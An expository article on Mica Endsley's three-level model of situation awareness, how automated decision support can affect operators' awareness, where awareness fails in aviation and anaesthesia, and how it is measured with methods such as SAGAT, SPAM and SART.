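# Endsley's model of situation awareness and its use in judging automated decision support

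## What situation awareness is, and why decision support is judged by it

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means for the task at hand, and what will probably happen next. The idea belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, power plant operators and military commanders all act on this knowledge, and many now get part of it from software. The best-known account comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who published a definition in 1988 and a full theory in 1995.

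Pilots had the idea of situation awareness before researchers did. In a chapter of the conference volume *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce), Endsley traces it to the military aircrews of the First World War. American fighter pilots who came back from Korea and Vietnam used the term for the deciding factor in a dogfight, which was seeing the opponent's move and anticipating the next one slightly before the opponent could do the same.

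The term then spread before people agreed on what it meant. In the same volume, Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, collected some of the definitions. One author called situation awareness a skill, another called it a "sixth sense", and others tied it to a pilot's surroundings and mission. Endsley objected that most definitions did not apply across occupations. She intended hers to, and her chapter applies it to refineries, nuclear plants, fire crews and ordinary driving. The concept later spread to medicine. The publication list of SA Technologies, Endsley's company, includes a 2013 article on anaesthesia that she wrote with four co-authors for the journal *Anesthesiology*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses her definition word for word for military command posts where people work alongside AI. Researchers who test language models also speak of "situational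 awareness", but they mean a model's knowledge of whether it is in a test or in real use.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels. At Level 1, a person perceives the "elements" around them that fall within a certain "volume of time and space". Level 2 is "comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "projection", or predicting what state the elements will soon be in.

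The *elements* are whatever the person has to keep track of. For a pilot they include other aircraft, mountains and warning lights, each with its location, speed or colour. For someone running an automated factory they are machines, parts, flows and backlogs. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (Endsley, 2000), a set of slides for the Royal Aeronautical Society, lists dozens of elements for aircraft alone, from fuel and icing to runway assignments and, for fighter pilots, the enemy's intentions. Endsley thinks the elements are the only part of situation awareness that must be worked out separately for each kind of role.

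A *volume of time and space* marks off the part of the world that matters. Endsley describes it as a mental boundary that shrinks and grows as tasks change. A pilot who switches tasks may suddenly need to know about a different set of aircraft. In a power plant, the boundary moves between subsystems, and physical distance is largely irrelevant. The phrase includes time because people build up awareness over a period, so what they know at any instant includes some of the recent past. One glance at an altimeter gives the aircraft's height, but it takes at least two to find out that the aircraft is descending.

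*Comprehension of their meaning* involves combining separate facts to understand the situation. For example, a commander who sees three enemy aircraft infers something about their purpose from where they are and how close together they are. Endsley says that a novice may perceive the same things as an expert but understand them much less well.

*Projection* is predicting how the situation will develop. An air traffic controller has to work out which runways will be free and which flight paths will cross, and a driver has to foresee a collision early enough to brake. Endsley limits projection to the near future, the period in which the person still has to decide what to do.

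The definition does not mention goals, but it is hard to apply without them. A person's goals determine which elements are relevant, and in Endsley's account an element's meaning is its significance for those goals. Two people looking at the same screen may therefore need to know quite different things. A pilot trying to bomb a target needs to watch different elements from a pilot trying to shoot down an enemy aircraft, and one pilot may switch between these aims within a single flight. Adding correct facts to a display therefore does not improve awareness if none of them bears on what the user is trying to do.

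### Mental model and situation model

Endsley distinguishes a *mental model*, which is lasting knowledge of how a kind of system or situation works, from a *situation model*, which is the mental model filled in with what the person believes is true now. Endsley uses "situation model" and "situation awareness" to mean the same thing.

Endsley's example is a car engine. A driver can know in general that engines burn fuel and heat up, and that a hot engine low on coolant will soon be in trouble. This knowledge is a mental model, and it applies even to engines the driver has never seen. The situation model describes the engine the driver is using now, including how much fuel is left, how hot the engine is and whether it is getting hotter. The mental model changes slowly, with training and experience, while the situation model can go out of date within seconds.

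A person's mental model and situation model can fail independently. A mechanic with an excellent mental model still has a poor situation model if he has not looked at the gauge. A learner may read the gauge correctly but lack the general knowledge needed to recognize that the reading matters. Training can repair a mental model before the shift begins, but a situation model depends on what the person sees and does during the shift.

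When the work changes, background knowledge can become something an operator has to monitor. The National Academies give the example of how tasks are split between person and machine. In older systems the split was fairly fixed, so an operator could learn it once and keep it as part of a mental model. If tasks pass back and forth between a person and an AI system during the work, the operator has to keep track of the current split, along with everything else that changes.

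### Awareness, decision and performance

In Endsley's model, situation awareness leads to a decision, and the decision leads to an action. She treats the three as separate, even though they are closely connected in practice.

The connection is closest in what Endsley calls dynamic tasks. Much of the older theory of decision-making dealt with choices such as which apartment to rent, where the options don't change while the person compares them. A fire commander or a controller makes many decisions in a short time, and each depends on an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Endsley draws on studies of fire commanders by the psychologist Gary Klein, who rarely found them weighing one option against another. Mostly they worked out what kind of fire they had, and recognizing it brought the response to mind. If that is how experts decide, most of the difficulty lies in understanding the situation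 correctly, and even a very well-trained person who misreads it will do the wrong thing.

Endsley's example of this is the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed everyone on board. The crew had confusing identification signals and no direct information on changes in the aircraft's altitude, and they mistook it for a hostile one. Their plan for a hostile aircraft was to warn it off and to fire if it ignored the warning. Endsley argues that the error was in the crew's understanding of the situation ("this aircraft is hostile") and that their decision followed properly from it. On this reading, more practice in the rules of engagement would not have saved the airliner, but a better altitude display might have. The distinction between understanding and decision is perhaps less clear than she suggests, because the crew or its navy also decides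 how sure the crew must be before it treats an aircraft as hostile. But the distinction still changes where an investigator looks for the fault.

Crews can also make bad decisions when their situation awareness is good. In Endsley's review of accidents at major air carriers between 1989 and 1992, situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. She also reported that 26.6% of the human-error aircraft accidents she studied involved poor decisions by crews whose awareness seemed adequate. These shares total more than 100%, so if both describe the same set of accidents, some accidents must count in both. That is plausible, because a crew makes many decisions on one flight and can go wrong in more than one way. Both figures depend on someone judging afterwards what a crew knew, so they are better evidence that poor awareness and poor decisions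 occur separately than of how often each occurs.

A person with poor situation awareness can also avoid a bad outcome by luck. Endsley borrows an example from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, of a person who finds out that the ground is icy only by slipping on it. Someone else who is equally unaware of the ice may cross it without falling.

In an experiment that Endsley published in 1990 and summarises in her chapter in Gilson and colleagues, awareness went with better performance only among subjects who had the technical and operational ability to use it. Subjects with poor awareness did not necessarily do badly, provided they realised their awareness was poor and acted more cautiously. Endsley concludes that good awareness makes good performance more likely but cannot guarantee it. Someone judging a tool therefore cannot infer from a run of good outcomes that the people using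 it knew what was going on.

### Decision support and the four stages of automation

A decision support system gathers, interprets or ranks information, or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Examples range from a display that sorts radar tracks by urgency to an AI system that proposes a treatment.

To say how much of the work such a system does, researchers commonly use a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over to a greater or lesser extent:

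- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing what to do
- acting on the choice

In air defence, for instance, a machine at the first stage detects and tracks an aircraft. At the second stage, it combines speed, course and identification signals into a label such as "probably hostile". At the third, it proposes a warning or a shot, and at the fourth, it fires. Decision support can extend to the first three stages, but it leaves the choice to the person.

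Endsley divides the task slightly differently, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. In her table, "decision support" is an arrangement in which the person and computer share the monitoring and the generating of options, the person selects an option, and the computer implements it. Generating and selecting options are a single stage in the other scheme. Separating them makes it easier to see that a person can keep the final choice but have had little part in generating the options.

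Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A controller who now reads conflicts between flight paths off a list, instead of working them out, may learn less about the traffic. In their framework, designers therefore first consider how a given degree of automation affects the person. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants) and loss of skill. Designers then consider the machine's reliability as a secondary criterion.

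A decision support tool can be judged by its recommendations or by how well its user understands the situation. Testing the recommendations only requires running the tool on a few thousand cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. Testing the user's understanding requires having a person work with the tool and checking, partway through, whether they can tell what is happening and what is about to happen. Endsley was already calling for this second kind of test in her chapter in Gilson and colleagues. Vendors were selling tools for projecting future states as decision support, and she wanted trials to see whether the tools added anything to what people could do without them. She was also wary of displays that show only the items the system ranks as high priority, because a user who has to change goals quickly may need what the filter removed. She wrote that a technology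 may raise awareness of some things at the expense of others, so a test has to cover everything the user needs to be aware of.

Even when a tool gives good recommendations, the person making the decision needs situation awareness. Endsley says that people do not generally seek it for its own sake, and that its value lies in the decisions it supports. If a tool were always right and the user only had to accept its advice, the user would not need situation awareness, but there would also be little reason to leave the decision with a person. The decision is usually left with a person because the tool will sometimes be wrong, because it lacks some fact the person has, or because the goal may change halfway through. In each case, the person needs a picture of the situation that does not come only from the recommendation. According to the National Academies, people overseeing an AI system also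 need to know how well it is performing now, how well it is likely to perform next, and what information it has.

The two scores measure different things, so a tool can do well on the first and badly on the second. Endsley expected as early as 1987 that automation would make awareness harder to keep, since people who no longer work with the information themselves may lose track of it. Decision support is a harder case for her model to explain, because the person still reads the screen and makes the choice, yet their awareness can get worse even while the recommendations stay sound.

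## How a person perceives, understands and projects a situation

Endsley's model describes how a person builds a picture of a situation, so it also indicates where that picture can go wrong. An invented case from air traffic control illustrates the steps.

One airliner is flying east, level at 35,000 feet. Another is flying north, climbing from 31,000 feet to 37,000. Each covers eight nautical miles a minute, and their paths cross at a point 40 miles ahead of the eastbound aircraft and 44 miles ahead of the northbound one. The controller must keep them at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, a common standard under radar control. They are now nearly 60 miles and 4,000 feet apart, so they look safe on the screen. But the northbound aircraft is climbing at only 800 feet a minute. In five minutes the eastbound aircraft will be over the crossing point, and the northbound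 one will be four miles short of it, also at 35,000 feet.

### Level 1: perceiving the elements

At Level 1, a person perceives what they can see, hear or feel, directly or through instruments. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, describe how this information reaches the person. A technical system detects only part of what is out there, its display presents only part of what the system detected, and the person takes in only part of what the display presents. For the controller, radar and onboard equipment supply each aircraft's position and height, and a label on the screen shows the figures, but the controller still has to look at the label.

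The senses first process the whole scene at once and pick up simple properties such as colour, movement and closeness. Things that stand out then draw focused attention, which a person needs to recognise an object and take in its details. Level 1 produces a set of elements with their current values. Here the elements are two aircraft, with their heights, speeds and headings and, after a second look, the rate of the climb.

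People can attend to only a few things at a time. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory (the small store that holds what a person is thinking about now) as critical limits on awareness. Operators cope with limited attention by sampling, which means checking one value after another and returning to each repeatedly. If the controller checks the northbound aircraft's label every 30 seconds, the height the controller remembers is never more than 400 feet off.

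Sampling goes wrong when people misjudge how often a value changes or forget what they have already checked. Attending to one thing also leaves less attention for others. In a study that Endsley cites in her chapter in Gilson and colleagues, the US Air Force researcher M. L. Fracker found that pilots divided their limited attention among elements of the situation according to how much each could contribute to the task.

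Endsley lists five ways Level 1 can fail. The data may be unavailable or hard to make out, or the person may not look at them, misread them, or take them in and then forget them. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, give examples from anonymous reports to a German database. An emergency doctor did not hear a beeper over the noise of an intensive care unit. In an operating room, a surgeon leaned on a patient's arm and squeezed the drip lines shut. Drapes hid the lines, and the anaesthetist was reading the patient's record. The patient began to move when the surgeons made the first cut.

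A controller who overlooks an aircraft's climb rate needs a different remedy from one whose screen provides no way to find it. In a commentary in Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, Charles Billings of Ohio State University takes up Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, and attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could get from the information available. If expert operators regularly fall short of attainable awareness, Billings argues, either the display presents the information badly or nobody has taught them where to find it and how to read it. If even attainable awareness is too poor, the information never reaches them in a usable form, and training will not help.

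Stress makes people more likely to overlook information, because under threat or heavy workload they narrow their attention to what seems central. In 1972 the crew of an L-1011 airliner were so absorbed by a problem with the nose-gear indicator that they did not notice the aircraft descending. It crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people. Endsley points out that people in this state are often sure they are attending to the most important thing. To check, they would have to look at what they have left out.

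### Level 2: understanding what they mean

At Level 2 the person combines the separate elements and compares them with their current goals. The controller knows that one aircraft is level at 35,000 feet, that the other is on its way to 37,000, and that their routes cross. Together these facts mean that the northbound aircraft will climb through the other's height, and that their present instructions do not guarantee the required distance when it does. The controller has to infer this because neither aircraft's label shows it.

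Novices often fail at this level because they lack a mental model, but people can also fail by applying the wrong one. In one report that Schulz and colleagues analysed, a patient arrived in intensive care with a type of syringe pump unfamiliar to the staff. The pump contained a cardiovascular drug, and the patient accidentally received a large dose. The coders judged that all the information was available but that the person at the pump misunderstood how it worked.

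Experts often settle on an interpretation very early. Endsley cites Mosier and Chidester (1991), who found that airline crews made almost reflexive judgements from a few critical items and then spent further time checking those judgements. This can work well. The best crews collected a substantial part of their information after they had decided. But if the first few items point to the wrong mental model, the person makes what Endsley calls a *representational error*. The person then interprets new information using the wrong model, so facts that should count against it can seem to support it. A machine's recommendation may also be the starting point for such an interpretation.

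### Level 3: projecting what comes next

At Level 3 the person uses their understanding of the situation, together with the rates of change, to predict how the situation will develop. The controller predicts that in five minutes the two aircraft will be at the same height and four miles apart, which is closer than the rules allow. This forecast gives the controller time to act, because the northbound aircraft will not reach 34,000 feet for another three and three-quarter minutes, and an instruction to level off there would keep it 1,000 feet below the other.

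Projection is hard for someone who has to do it step by step. Endsley cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who says that a person making a prediction must keep in mind the present conditions, the future ones, the rules that lead from the first to the second, and the actions that would suit the future conditions. A controller with a dozen other aircraft on the screen has little mental capacity left for this. Endsley and Jones therefore expect operators, particularly inexperienced ones, to benefit from displays that do some of the projecting.

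Projection can fail even when a person fully understands the present situation. According to Gary Klein, some people are poor at imagining how a situation will develop. Others extend the current trend too far. An aircraft usually climbs more slowly as the air gets thinner, so a controller who assumes it will keep climbing at its present rate may expect it to climb above another aircraft sooner than it will.

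### How memory takes over part of the work

Few people could control air traffic if they had to do all this in working memory. Endsley's earlier writing showed working memory as a separate store between perception and long-term memory. She later treated it as the currently active part of long-term memory. On this view, seeing a familiar aircraft on the screen activates what the controller already knows about such aircraft, so the controller does not have to assemble everything afresh in a small, separate store. This fits Endsley's 1989 finding that expert fighter pilots could retrieve their awareness of a situation from long-term memory.

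Mental models are the most important of these long-term structures. To explain how they work, Endsley draws on *Induction* (1986), by John Holland, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Paul Thagard. A mental model in their sense has two main parts. One is a categorisation function, *P*, which sorts real things into a smaller number of kinds. For example, it classifies a particular symbol on the screen as "loaded airliner, climbing". The other is a transition function, *T′*, which gives the next state of a thing of that kind.

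The real world has its own rule of change, *M*. If *x* is the present state of the world, a good model satisfies

*T′*(*P*(*x*)) = *P*(*M*(*x*)).

A person categorises the present situation and uses that category to predict what will happen. The world then changes, and the person categorises the result. The person's mental model is good to the extent that the prediction matches this second category. People improve their mental models by repeatedly comparing predictions with outcomes. An air traffic controller whose predictions keep failing for heavily loaded aircraft in hot weather can treat those aircraft as a separate category or learn a better rule for how they climb.

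The model also contains default values, which the person assumes about a given kind of thing until something signals an exception. They let an expert work with incomplete information. Endsley and Jones argue that an experienced pilot who lacks some facts about an enemy aircraft can make reasonable assumptions about it, while a novice would be stuck.

A person can be unsure about either part of the model. The controller may doubt that the aircraft is a loaded airliner, or may be certain of that but unsure how fast such an aircraft climbs. Endsley treats this confidence as part of situation awareness because it affects how people act on what they know. She adds that small shifts in confidence can dramatically change a conclusion. If the controller is just confident enough in the climb to leave the aircraft alone, then with slightly more doubt they may give an instruction.

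Alongside mental models, people store patterns of typical situations, called *schemata*. Some schemata have a ready-made sequence of actions attached, called a *script*. Endsley and Jones describe a fighter pilot who perceives several aircraft in a certain arrangement and recognises them as enemy jets. The pilot matches the arrangement to a known formation (Level 2), and the formation suggests how the jets are likely to attack (Level 3). A script then supplies the evasive manoeuvre. The pilot needs only the best-fitting stored pattern, not an exact match, and the whole process can be almost instantaneous.

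Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. Endsley and Jones cite a study by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) of 183 decisions by tactical commanders. The commanders used recognition in 95% of them. In 87% of those cases they matched features to a familiar kind of situation, and in the rest they built a story to explain what they were seeing.

Endsley and Jones also note that most of the pilots lost in the Vietnam air war were lost in their first ten missions. They infer that new pilots had not yet formed the models and patterns they needed, and say that the US Air Force set up its Red Flag combat exercises to let new pilots gain experience safely. The losses are weak evidence for this explanation, because the least able pilots would also tend to be shot down early.

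### Goals direct attention, and events redirect it

Goals determine which mental model a person uses, and the model then directs attention. Suppose the controller is lining up arrivals for a nearby airport. That goal activates a model of arrival sequences, so the controller looks at the spacing and speed of the arriving aircraft, interprets them as parts of the sequence, and issues instructions to bring the sequence closer to the plan. The controller glances only occasionally at the two aircraft on crossing routes. Endsley calls this goal-driven processing, and it is efficient because the controller searches only for what the current goal requires.

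Data-driven processing starts from something in the environment. A flashing warning, or a chance glance at the northbound aircraft's slow climb, interrupts the controller's work on arrivals and activates the more urgent goal of keeping two aircraft apart. The new goal activates a different model, which directs the controller's attention to climb rates and times to the crossing point. Once the controller has told the northbound aircraft to level off, the arrivals become the main goal again.

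Endsley and Jones think that awareness depends on alternating between pursuing a goal and reacting to what stands out, and that serious problems begin when a person stops doing either. People who only react become overloaded and do not get their own tasks done, while those who only pursue the current goal miss information that should make them change it. Endsley and Jones therefore advise designers to always display an overview of the situation, and to reserve colour and flashing lights for events that call for a change of goal. A display that flashes for trivial reasons pulls the controller away from useful work.

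Habit can also block the change. With practice, many tasks become automatic and need very little attention. Endsley's example is the driver who follows the usual route home, stops at the lights, responds to other cars' brake lights, and afterwards remembers almost nothing of the trip. She thinks such a driver was probably aware of the road, paying enough attention to trigger the right actions but too little to distinguish the trip from many others. She says more data are needed on how much awareness people have in this state.

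When a driver means to stop at a shop on the way home, the "drive home" habit suppresses the unusual goal, and the driver may pass the shop's sign without connecting it with the errand. Something similar could happen to a controller who has handled the same two daily flights a hundred times without a conflict. So Endsley and Jones welcome automatic habits in physical skills such as handling an aircraft's controls, but want operators to guard against them in the mental work of critical situations.

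### Why the levels are not a strict sequence

In Endsley's account, perception feeds comprehension and comprehension feeds projection, but influence also runs the other way. What a person understands and expects affects where they look next, and default values can supply facts they never perceived. The numbering of the levels makes it easy to read the model as a one-way sequence, and some critics have objected that it is linear. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a paper on people who supervise autonomous vehicles from a distance, describes Level 3, projection, as "a serial product of Levels 1 and 2".

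For example, suppose the controller sees that the northbound aircraft is climbing to 37,000 feet but doesn't check how fast. The controller's mental model includes the usual climb rate for this type of aircraft, 1,500 feet a minute, so the controller assumes that rate. The table compares the assumed climb with the real one.

| Minutes from now | Distance between the aircraft (nautical miles) | Northbound height the controller expects (feet) | Northbound height in fact (feet) |
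|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5 | 31,000 | 31,000 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 32,500 | 31,800 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 34,000 | 32,600 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 35,500 | 33,400 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 37,000 | 34,200 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 37,000 | 35,000 |

There is no conflict on the assumed figures. The northbound aircraft would be level at 37,000 feet after four minutes, 2,000 feet above the other aircraft and more than 14 miles from it. The controller has a complete picture, with an understanding of the present and a forecast of the future, but it depends on a fact that the controller assumed and did not perceive. The reasoning is sound, and the assumption would be true on most days.

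If asked what was going to happen, this controller would give a clear answer without indicating that one of the figures was a guess. The controller might not realize it was a guess, unless they still had some doubt about the climb rate.

Default values cause harm in real work too. In another of the reports that Schulz and colleagues studied, a nurse changed a syringe for a patient with complex pain and filled it with ketamine at 50 milligrams per millilitre, the usual strength for sedation. The medication order correctly specified 1 milligram per millilitre, and someone noticed the mistake at the change of shift. Schulz and colleagues classify this as an error of comprehension because the information was available but the nurse apparently relied on the standard value.

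Expectations also affect perception directly. Endsley and Jones report that people process information faster when it agrees with what they expect, and are more likely to make a mistake when it does not. A briefing before a mission can therefore speed up a crew's perception, but it can also mislead them if the enemy does something unexpected. A controller who expects to see 34,000 on a label is slightly more likely to misread 32,600.

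### Where awareness breaks down in practice

For *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of incidents that pilots, controllers and others report voluntarily, for the term "situational awareness". They sorted the errors in those reports by level. Of the pilots' errors, 76% were in perception, about 20% in comprehension and only a few per cent in projection. In 35% of all the errors, the information was present but the person did not attend to it.

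That 35% is nearly half of the perception errors. More data on the display would not have prevented these errors, and might have made them worse by giving the pilot more to look at. The figure was similar in a review of airliner accidents that Endsley and Jones cite, where poor awareness caused by problems of attention accounted for 31% of the accidents involving pilot error.

The exact split between types of error is less certain than the importance of attention. People choose whether to report an incident, and can report only what they later realised had happened. The choice of search term also skews the sample towards incidents that someone had already thought of as a loss of awareness. Projection errors may be rarer in the reports than in the cockpit, because a pilot is more likely to write down a missed reading than a vague expectation that turned out wrong.

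Schulz and colleagues applied the same classification to anaesthesia and intensive care. They took 200 consecutive eligible cases from the German database, and two experts independently judged whether an error of awareness lay behind the critical action and, if so, at which level. They found such an error in 163 cases. Errors of perception accounted for 38% of all 200 cases, errors of comprehension for 31.5% and errors of projection for 12%, or about 47%, 39% and 15% of the awareness errors.

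Comprehension therefore plays a much larger part here than it does among the pilots, even though the experts counted only the most basic error when errors at several levels were connected, which lowered the count for comprehension. If staff did not use a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and so did not realise that the patient's oxygen was falling, the case counted as an error of perception. Perhaps hospital work depends more on interpretation, since a patient's body is harder to model than an aircraft. The difference could also come from how the experts coded the cases. The two agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an awareness error, but in only 66.9% on its level. Their kappa for the level, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They settled their disagreements by re-evaluating and discussing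 the cases.

This disagreement is understandable if the levels affect one another. When a nurse ignores a label because she assumes the syringe contains the usual drug, her assumption causes a failure of perception, so a coder could reasonably choose either level. Irwin and Kelly, in *Airline pilot situation awareness*, built a model from 223 reports in the NASA database and made attention a separate stage before perception and interpretation. This might make some cases easier to classify, because it separates pilots who never looked from those who looked and misread what they saw.

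### Noticing that the picture is wrong

A false picture does little harm if the person soon finds out. According to Endsley, the main clue is a mismatch between what the person expected and what they perceive. A value may differ from the expected one, an unexpected event may occur, or an expected event may fail to occur. For example, the controller expects to see the northbound aircraft at 32,500 feet after one minute, but the label reads 31,800. If the controller has asked the pilot to report on reaching 37,000 feet, the report expected after four minutes does not come.

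A person can respond to a mismatch by changing plans, adjusting the existing mental model or replacing it with another. Endsley thinks people often keep adjusting a model when they should replace it. The controller might decide that the label is slow to update, or that the aircraft will soon climb faster. With either explanation, the controller keeps the forecast and loses some of the time left to act.

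In a 1997 experiment, Debra Jones tested how well air traffic controllers recover from this kind of error. She gave them a false picture of a traffic situation and then presented cues that contradicted it. The controllers detected the error from only 35% of the cues. When the cue was the absence of something they expected, they detected the error 56% of the time.

Surprisingly, the controllers did better when something was missing, even though an absence does nothing to attract the eye. This is possibly because a mental model predicts particular events at particular times, so a missing event contradicts it directly, whereas an odd reading could have an innocent explanation. This works only if the person expected the event. A controller who was not waiting for the pilot's report would not have noticed that it was late. Even with such cues, the controllers missed the error 44% of the time.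 Because Jones planted the false picture, her figures do not show how often controllers form one in ordinary work, but they suggest that a controller who has formed one cannot count on the next contradictory reading to correct it.

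## How situation awareness is measured

In her 1997 experiment, Debra Jones knew what the controllers wrongly believed because she had planted the belief herself. Most researchers instead have to find out what a person believes about the situation and compare it with the truth, ideally without changing the belief by asking about it. They have not agreed on how to do this. Systems in operational testing are commonly required to maintain or improve users' awareness, but according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), testers have no single standard method or metric for it.

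### Deciding what to ask

In Endsley's approach, the questions come from *goal-directed task analysis*, which identifies a role's goals, the decisions those goals require, and the information needed for them at each of the three levels. Analysts usually interview experienced people in the role and ask what they would ideally want to know, whether or not a current display supplies it.

One of an air traffic controller's goals is to keep aircraft safely apart, which includes deciding whether either of two aircraft needs a new instruction. To decide, the controller must predict how close the two will come (Level 3). That prediction depends on understanding that their routes cross and that one will climb through the other's height (Level 2), which in turn depends on knowing their positions, heights, headings, speeds and climb rates (Level 1). Repeating this analysis for every goal produces a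 list of what the controller needs to know, and each item can become a question. Because the list is based on goals rather than a particular screen, a tester can ask the same questions of people who use a decision support tool and people who work without it.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) publish a full set of 91 such questions in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. (This Endsley is Tristan Endsley of the Draper Laboratory, not Mica Endsley.) The questions are for a simplified cockpit task designed by NASA, in which people watch gauges, take over when an autopilot fails, retune radios and switch pumps to keep fuel tanks within limits. A Level 1 question is whether a given pump is on. A Level 2 question is whether the fuel in a tank is rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it. A Level 3 question is whether the tank will pass its limit within 30 seconds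 if nobody touches the pumps.

The analysis leaves a lot to judgement. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes the published instructions as largely conceptual and ambiguous in places, so two analysts could produce different questions for the same role. This matters in product testing because questions that cover only what a tool displays will make the tool look good.

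### SAGAT: freezing the simulation

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988 as a way to ask people these questions during a simulated task. The participant works normally until the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The participant then answers the questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. Experimenters score the answers against the simulator's record of the situation at the freeze. They accept a numerical answer if it falls within a tolerance they set beforehand, which should reflect how large an error would matter in the job. If the simulator has no record of the answer, experts who know the whole situation supply it.

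*Measuring Situation Awareness* sets out the recommended procedure. Participants get three to five practice trials. The first freeze comes no earlier than three minutes into a trial, later ones follow at intervals of three to six minutes, and each lasts two minutes at most. A scenario should have at least two or three freezes, with about 10 to 15 questions at each. Participants who cannot predict when a freeze will come or which questions will be asked have little chance to prepare, for instance by memorising a few values they expect to come up.

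Suppose a simulator freezes two minutes into the case of the two crossing airliners. The northbound aircraft is climbing at 800 feet a minute, but the controller has assumed the usual 1,500. The table gives one question for each level of situation awareness, with tolerances invented for the example.

| Level | Question | True state | Accepted answer | Controller's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
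| 1 | How high is the northbound aircraft? | 32,600 feet | Within 300 feet | 34,000 feet | 0 |
| 2 | Which aircraft, if any, has instructions to climb through another's height on a crossing route? | The northbound one | Exact match | The northbound one | 1 |
| 3 | Without new instructions, which aircraft will come too close to each other in the next five minutes? | These two, in about three minutes | Both aircraft named | None | 0 |

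The controller understands how the two routes relate but has the height wrong, which has made the forecast wrong too. A total of one out of three would hide this, so the recommended procedure is to score the levels separately. One wrong answer from one person could also be a slip, so researchers compare the share of correct answers across many freezes and participants, for example with and without a tool.

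The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) requires pausing the task to question the operator, which mostly confines it to simulators. It samples a few moments in a session and covers only what the analysts thought to ask. Unless the experimenters also collect confidence ratings, a lucky guess scores the same as knowledge.

### SPAM: asking while the work goes on

SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the task running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks one question at a time, and the participant may wait for a convenient moment to answer. Researchers score both accuracy and response time, on the assumption that people answer fastest when they already know the answer and next fastest when they know exactly where to look. SPAM can therefore measure skill at finding information, which SAGAT does not. An experienced operator may choose to read a number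 from the screen only when it becomes relevant, and so fail a SAGAT question about it without being any worse at the job.

But if the experimenter asks our controller for the northbound aircraft's height, the controller looks at the label and correctly answers "32,600". Only a short delay indicates that the controller did not already know. Worse, the question improves the awareness it was supposed to measure, because the controller has now seen that the aircraft is lower than expected and may prevent the conflict.

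A slow answer is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a heavy workload rather than poor awareness. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that SPAM scores correlate with workload. She also argues that letting people postpone questions biases the sample. People answer when they are less busy, so the researcher learns least about busy moments, when awareness is perhaps most likely to fail.

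### Self-ratings and performance

A much cheaper method is to have people rate their own awareness. The best-known questionnaire is SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which participants usually fill in after a trial. They rate how much the situation demanded of their attention (*D*), how much attention and information they had available to meet it (*S*, for supply), and how well they understood it (*U*). The usual score is

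SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

A self-rating cannot pick up an error that the person has not noticed. Our controller would give a high rating for understanding, because nothing in the picture seems to be missing. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. One study used a related test called QUASA, in which people answer true-or-false questions and rate their confidence in each answer. It found that SART scores rose with confidence and fell as accuracy increased. People also tend to rate their awareness more favourably when they have just done well.

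The formula is also a problem for testing decision support, because a tool that makes the work less demanding lowers *D* and so raises the SART score, even if the user knows no more than before. SART is still useful as a measure of how well informed people feel, which affects whether they check anything.

Other researchers infer awareness from performance, which simulators log anyway. But luck, caution and skill also affect performance. One review of research in sport found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, and suggested that this was because performance in sport depends too heavily on physical ability. The inference is particularly unreliable with decision support, because someone who accepts every recommendation from a good tool will perform well however little they know about the situation.

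In a narrower version of this method, researchers plant one hazard in the task and check whether the person reacts. This gives some evidence of the person's awareness of that hazard but, as Smith and colleagues point out, it can miss lapses elsewhere in the scenario.

### Do the freezes disturb the task, or test memory?

Critics of SAGAT have mainly argued that stopping the task changes it and that blanking the displays turns the exercise into a memory test.

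Endsley examined the first objection by looking for studies that measured whether the questions harmed performance or raised workload. None of the 11 studies of SAGAT found such an effect, while 6 of the 15 studies of SPAM did. SAGAT stops the task to ask its questions, whereas SPAM asks them one at a time while the person keeps working, which may explain the difference.

Eleven studies without a significant effect are weaker evidence than they sound, because experiments in this field tend to be small and can easily miss a moderate effect. They also leave part of the objection unanswered. In 1995, cockpit automation researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that the questions may act as cues. Someone asked about an aircraft's climb rate may recall it for the first time in ten minutes, or realise that they should have been watching it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that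 researchers still need to find out whether freezes change awareness in this way without changing performance. Cueing is less of a problem in a comparison between two displays if both groups get the same questions, since it should help both. It could still hide a difference if one display leaves users with more to be reminded of.

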